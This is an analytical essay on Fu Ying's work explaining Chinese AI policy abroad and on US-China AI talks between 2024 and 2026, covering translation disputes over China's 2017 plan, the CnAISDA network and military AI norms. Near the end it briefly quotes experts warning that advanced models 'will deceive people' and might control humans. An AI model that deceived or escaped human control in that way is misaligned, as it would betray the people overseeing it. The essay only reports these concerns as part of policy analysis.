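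A larger gap in Fu's account is China's own military AI. The US government justified its 2022 chip controls partly by the danger that China would use the chips to modernise its armed forces, and Fu never answers this concern. She does not discuss Chinese military programmes in the speech, in Paris or in the *Horizons* essay, although the essay mentions official papers on regulating the military use of AI. An American who believes that exported chips end up in Chinese weapons will therefore find no reason in her texts to support lifting the controls. She could argue that the controls give China more reason to build alone and less reason to talk. Her remark about the atmosphere hints at this argument, but she does not develop it.

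### The rules she proposes

Fu calls for rules far more often than she drafts them. In the speech she wants countries to develop "compatible ethical norms and industrial rules" for AI platforms that operate across borders, and common rules for "safe, reliable and responsible AI". In Paris she offered principles for managing the relationship, such as mutual respect and peaceful coexistence, but these are not specific to AI.

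The two concrete norms in *Horizons* come from the joint project of CISS and Brookings. One is to ban using AI-enabled weapons against nuclear power plants, large dams and similar sites. The other is to build international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, into the weapons themselves. Fu calls the progress encouraging despite growing mistrust, but does not claim that either government has adopted the norms.

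Part of the ban is already law. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits most attacks on dams and nuclear power stations if the attacks could release floods or radiation and kill many civilians. China has joined the protocol, while the United States signed but never ratified it. A joint promise covering AI-enabled weapons would therefore be a newer commitment for the United States than for China.

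Programming a weapon to follow the whole law of war is much harder than giving it a list of protected sites, because there is no agreed formula for weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack.

Fu mentions verification as a Cold War achievement but suggests no way to verify AI agreements, even though she reports the view in *The Age of AI* that limits on software are very hard to police. Chinese reluctance makes verification harder. Cai thinks China can support compatible formats for testing models and shared terms for risk, but should not let safety evaluation become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of a model's training data or weights (the numerical values that determine its behaviour).

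For now, the most practical rules are those that work without inspectors. A ban on attacking dams partly qualifies, because everyone can see a breached dam, though they may not be able to tell whether AI chose the target. So does a channel for warning the other government about an accident, because a government that sends a warning also protects itself from retaliation. A requirement that every armed drone wait for human approval would need inspectors.

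Xiao's proposals are closer to something officials could negotiate. She suggests identifying categories of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyber incidents, writing a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber operations, and naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. The first takes the idea of protecting certain sites from weapons and applies it to computer networks.

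### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

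The first session took place that September in the United States, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited the Chinese commerce ministry. Trade negotiations were a convenient setting for discussing chips but ill-suited to Fu's military norms, because trade officials have no authority over military drones.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical except for the name of the technology. The governments had made little progress towards the shared vocabulary that Kissinger and his co-authors wanted. The White House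 called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government called it AI, although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent expected the two sides to use the November round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss") that the two governments would need to define what counts as a serious risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and settle what happens if one of them fails to report. People involved on the Chinese side said there had been too little time in September to deal with specific questions.

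The alert channel remained mostly an intention. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Abiri (2026) points out in the Chinese-language article *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* that such a channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

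The Shenzhen meeting tested Fu's claim that American restrictions obstruct cooperation. Xiao had advised against new restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Trump and Xi met three days later, and Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The new restrictions had not prevented an agreement, but they may still limit how much either government will reveal in technical talks. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained open.

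The military understanding broadly resembles what Fu wants, but it is vague. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that autonomously shot down a small object near a warship would break the first rule but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November. On 24 November, Abiri wrote that the next round of the dialogue was still due that month, but by early December it was unclear whether it had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

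Fu had called for this kind of cooperation since 2019, and Chinese officials now say similar things. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to govern AI well together and should discuss globally applicable rules, as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This similarity is not evidence that he or anyone else took the idea from her, because she and Chinese officials use the same official language. The fourteen rounds of talks between CISS and Brookings may have helped officials on both sides prepare, but no public evidence connects the talks to the leaders' decisions.

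Washington also had its own reasons to talk, which did not depend on friendly relations with Beijing. Former US officials argued in July that the dialogue would give their government valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

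## How she explains Chinese AI policy to foreign audiences

In the November 2019 speech, Fu says that Americans believe China wants to dominate the future of AI, and that this fear has led Washington to treat technology as a field of strategic rivalry. She attributes part of the fear to a misreading of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017 with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. If she is right, better translations and quicker explanations could ease the rivalry with little effort from either side.

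### The 2030 target

Her complaint is about one phrase in the State Council's 2017 plan, which sets the goal of becoming 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the English version that foreign analysts commonly use, translates this as "the world's primary AI innovation center". The English text of Fu's speech uses "a major innovation center", and she adds that China wants to be one of the world's centres, not the only one.

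Chinese allows both translations because it has no articles, its nouns seldom show whether they are singular or plural, and 主要 can mean either "major" or "main". The State Council uses both senses elsewhere in the plan. It refers to 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several, and it wants AI to become the 主要动力, or "main driving force", of industrial upgrading. The phrase about developed countries begins with the same four characters as the 2030 target, so Fu's "a major" is at least as good a translation as "primary".

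Her paraphrases are less convincing. She denies something the translators never wrote, because "primary" does not mean "only". She also omits the word 主要 when she says that China wants to be one of the world's innovation centres, which is a less ambitious goal that Canada could already claim to have met.

The rest of the plan gives foreign governments better reasons to worry than a missing article does. The State Council wants Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall by 2030 and to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology". It calls AI a new focus of international competition and says China must seize the strategic initiative and build a first-mover advantage. It also wants AI to support military command, war games and defence equipment. The government did not hide these military uses from foreigners. *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017),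 an English summary that the State Council published on the day the plan was released, mentions them. Fu leaves them out, along with a passage that would have helped her, in which the State Council admits that China lags behind developed countries in original research, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Chinese state media contributed to the confusion. The State Council's summary uses the phrase "a global innovation center", while Zhang (2017), in *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence*, a *China Daily* report from the same day, has "an innovation center". A day later Wang (2017), in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, wrote for the state broadcaster CGTN that China expected to be "the world's premier" centre. AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* uses "leading world center", which is milder than CGTN's wording. English explanations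 therefore existed from the start, but they disagreed. The stronger reading has lasted, and in 2025 Hürriyet Daily News' *'Marathon at F1 speed'* still gave Beijing's stated aim as becoming the world's leading centre.

Careful readers did not rely on that one phrase to judge the plan. Creemers, Triolo and Webster, three of its translators, took it seriously in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* because of its goals, its place in the bureaucracy and its long time horizon. A perfect translation would not have changed any of these. Nor would it settle more recent suspicions, which concern China's motives rather than the meaning of its announcements. Tsinghua CISS reported in September 2026 that some people in US policy circles saw the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on technology supply chains.

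### The 2019 speech in Chinese and English

Fu's own speech shows how meaning shifts on the way into English. Several passages came out milder in the *South China Morning Post*.

| Subject | Fu's Chinese notes, in translation | Newspaper version on the CISS site |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | A force in the United States is pushing for it. Many Asian leaders and the UN Secretary-General have warned against it. | "Some in Washington" seek it. The warnings are gone. |
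| American fear | Americans fear that China wants to dominate the future of AI. This is the main reason they treat technology as an arena for strategic contest with China. | American "concerns about China's AI ambitions" ignited the strategic rivalry. |
| High technology | The United States is trying to make it an arena for strategic contest, and China disagrees. | China does not share the American view of it as "an area of strategic rivalry". |
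| Making rules | China industrialised under basic rules that already existed, and now sees a responsibility to help make new ones. | China is increasingly aware of its "rule-making responsibilities". |

In the Chinese notes, China objects to something the United States is doing, but in the newspaper the two countries only see things differently. The cut to the passage on decoupling also weakens her case, because the Secretary-General's warning was her best evidence that people outside China shared the worry. Readers told that American concerns "ignited" a rivalry will assume that both countries are taking part in it, which Fu denies.

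Although the English article calls for accurate translations of Chinese documents, it also understates the targets in the State Council's plan. In Chinese, Fu quotes almost word for word the goal of reaching a world-leading level overall by 2030. In English, this becomes a goal to "move to the forefront", and the newspaper also cut the word "world" from the targets for 2020 and 2025.

Most of these differences probably come from editors rather than from a deliberate attempt by Fu to tell foreigners something different. The English text that CISS made from her notes keeps the reference to the Secretary-General, the word "fear" and the accusation that Washington is using high technology as a platform for rivalry. The English account of her 2025 Paris remarks is milder than the Chinese in one place and harsher in another. It mentions "efforts to block China's technological progress", while CISS's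 Chinese account has her blaming American "blockade and suppression". But it describes relations between the two countries as on a "downward trajectory", while the Chinese account describes them as fluctuating.

### Domestic rules as evidence of responsibility

Besides correcting misreadings, Fu tries to reassure foreigners by describing how China regulates AI at home. In 2019 she explained that lawmakers traditionally wait for social consensus before regulating, but AI needs governing as soon as people start to use it. The government, she said, had therefore chosen to encourage the industry while giving it general guidelines.

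The guidelines were eight principles from an expert committee that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up that February. They are separate from the six that CISS proposed. The committee called for AI that promotes harmony, treats people fairly, shares its benefits widely, respects privacy, and stays safe and under control. It also wanted everyone involved to share responsibility, work together openly, and adapt the rules quickly as the technology changes. Fu said the government would set up 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test the principles and collect feedback, and would apply them to research projects.

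Her Chinese notes give the zones their full name, "innovation and development" pilot zones. The English versions omit those words, which makes the zones sound as if they were set up to test ethics. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for regional trials mainly to bring AI products into use, train people and reform policy. The zones may well have tested the principles too, but Fu does not explain how officials would measure harmony or what would happen to a project that failed.

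In 2019 Fu could offer little beyond principles and rules on personal data. In the *Horizons* essay she lists rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content, as well as a safety framework that the government updated in September 2025 and a plan to issue more than 50 technical standards by 2026. This growth supports her claim that China takes regulation seriously.

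The list is hard to use, however, because she places binding rules beside a speech on "data silos" by the head of a science association and a congratulatory letter from Xi Jinping to a conference. She also gives Xi a larger role than in the 2019 speech, where he appears once, in a closing quotation. In *Horizons* she credits his diplomatic thought with guiding China's whole approach and says his 2025 Global Governance Initiative provides important guidance for governing AI.

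That is a conventional tribute and explains little about where the rules came from. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives a more useful history. According to the study, the government's immediate concern when it began regulating algorithms and deepfakes was "content security", meaning that AI should not disturb the information environment that the Communist Party controls. The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out safety assessments that focus mainly on politically sensitive output. Officials softened the final version because they wanted innovation to revive the economy after the pandemic.

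Fu's article in *Horizons* mentions none of this. She writes that the Chinese system aims to prevent abuse of AI in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields, but does not say which rule does so or how. She also omits some evidence in China's favour. Singer and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments. Foreign readers would have learned more about the most advanced models from these commitments than from Xi's letter.

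### The Paris panel

In Paris in February 2025, Fu defended Chinese policy in front of a specialist who disagreed with her. Someone asked why China had no AI safety institute like those of Britain and the United States, which are government bodies that test advanced models. According to CISS, she answered that China had set up an equivalent network with government support. She said many Chinese ministries, institutions and companies already worked on AI safety, and a network would let all of them take part, share knowledge and talk to foreign counterparts.

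The network is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its public debut at another event around the same summit. Singer and colleagues agree with Fu that it joins existing institutions, but they explain the choice less generously. They say several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the national institute, and a network spared the government from picking a winner. Both explanations can be true, since wanting everyone to participate and wanting to avoid a quarrel would lead to much the same design.

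Fu's word "equivalent" needs more qualification. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so CnAISDA's structure is not unusual. But Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that CnAISDA tested models itself or had its own staff or budget, while the British institute had over 100 staff and about £50 million a year. Some of CnAISDA's members do test models, but the association itself was mainly a body for foreigners to talk to, and its website was only in English.

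The network's name also depends on the language. Singer and colleagues point out that "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, and suggest that the order may suit what each audience wants to hear. Fu's usage only partly fits this, because her newspaper article puts safety first, but on stage she used the Chinese order, calling it the "AI Development and Safety Network", according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*.

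According to the BBC, Fu thanked Bengio for his "very, very long" report on AI safety, said the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages and admitted she had not finished it. She also said that the Chinese moved faster than the West "but it's full of problems", and that "risky stuff occurs" when development is rapid, without giving an example. CISS, her own centre, left these remarks out of its account, although they are among the frankest she has made about Chinese AI. Alondra Nelson, whom Zhao describes in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* as a central adviser on AI policy to the Biden administration, was also on the panel, but both CISS and the BBC concentrate on Fu and Bengio.

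When asked how the Chinese see the dangers of AI, Fu separated the risks of present applications from those of further development. For present applications, such as those in finance, healthcare and city management, she cited Chinese laws and companies that specialise in safety. For future systems, she cited diplomacy: the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration that China signed at the 2023 British summit, and a UN resolution that more than 140 countries supported. She named no Chinese rule that would stop a company from building a dangerous future model. The UN resolution has little to do with controlling such models, since it is about helping countries build their capacity in AI.

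Her sharpest disagreement with Bengio was over open-source models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. Fu argued that openness helps people find and fix security flaws quickly and fits the Chinese belief that technology should benefit the people. She worried more about some large companies' models, which are completely opaque. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

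Fu and Bengio were talking about different dangers. If an open model gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent, outsiders may find the flaw sooner, as Fu expects. But the developer cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded, and someone who wants the instructions can keep the old version. The owner of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, if the owner finds the flaw and chooses to act. Fu's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary defects than for the catastrophic misuse that worries Bengio. It also suits Chinese companies, most of which favour open models, as Fu noted in her newspaper article.

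### Her changing treatment of advanced AI

Fu opened the 2019 speech by saying everyone knew that superintelligent AI was still far off, then turned to existing systems, as she had in the 2019 paper. In Paris she said that China closely followed international discussion of AGI risks and that Chinese scientists broadly agreed with their foreign colleagues about AI safety.

The two statements are compatible, because a superintelligence would go far beyond the human level that AGI implies, and a government can study a danger it considers remote. But Fu had begun to treat the subject as a matter for policy, about five years after setting it aside in a sentence. She still gave no forecast. In *Horizons* she reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, fears AI may come to influence or even control people, but she does not say whether she shares this fear.

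Some of the Chinese scientists behind CnAISDA are much blunter than Fu. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humans would certainly be eliminated if they did nothing about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his later warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The same report cites Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to developing superhuman AI, has a motive to look for such allies. Still, the quotations show that Fu did not invent Chinese concern to please a foreign audience.

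They do not show that the government shares it to the same degree. At its launch, CnAISDA circulated a document in English and Chinese, which Singer and colleagues reprint. The English version calls for countries to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems and does not mention thresholds. The English version implies a stronger commitment, because setting a threshold would require a government to decide in advance how much danger is too much.

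### Interpreter, advocate or policy entrepreneur

Fu presents herself as an interpreter of China's intentions for foreigners. She does this well when she explains a phrase in the 2017 plan or the reasons for building a network. The BBC's reporter called her account of Chinese AI a "carefully-crafted glimpse behind the curtain", which suggests that she told the audience something new but chose what to reveal.

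Her choices make her look more like an advocate than an interpreter. In its 2017 plan, the State Council values AI for promptly understanding group psychology and for maintaining social stability. Fu mentions smart cities and healthcare but not this use, which many foreigners find the most troubling. In Paris, she summarised the Global AI Governance Initiative by citing its support for beneficial AI and for testing levels of risk. She left out its opposition to exclusive blocs and to the use of technology monopolies and unilateral measures to hold back other countries' AI. An interpreter would have included those clauses, since they show how Beijing connects AI governance with American chip controls.

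Two days after the panel, she led a group of Chinese scholars in a meeting with French journalists. China Daily (2025) reports her saying that "you do not hear the Chinese side defining the relationship as a competition", and that nobody should use AI to promote hegemony. She was speaking of overall relations with the United States, but the State Council had made international competition in AI one of the main themes of its 2017 plan. In June 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson similarly said that AI should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

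Singer and colleagues call Fu the "clear public champion" of CnAISDA and count her among the "policy entrepreneurs" behind it, people who use their connections in government and abroad to win official support for an idea. They note that academics often carry policy ideas to China's leaders, and that Tsinghua, where CnAISDA has its address and telephone number, is especially well placed to do so. Her explanations to foreigners would then be part of an effort to change policy at home, because foreign recognition of CnAISDA strengthens the Chinese experts who worry about catastrophic risks.

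Her public part in this is well documented, but there is little evidence of her influence in Beijing. CnAISDA's website does not mention her, and Singer and colleagues mostly document her work abroad: the Paris panel, the newspaper article and the dialogues with American think tanks. Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan have clearer records of pressing the issue inside China. Xue chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021, which included a call to keep AI under human control. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Fu, as a former vice minister, would have been useful for that even if she had not persuaded anyone in Beijing that advanced AI was dangerous.
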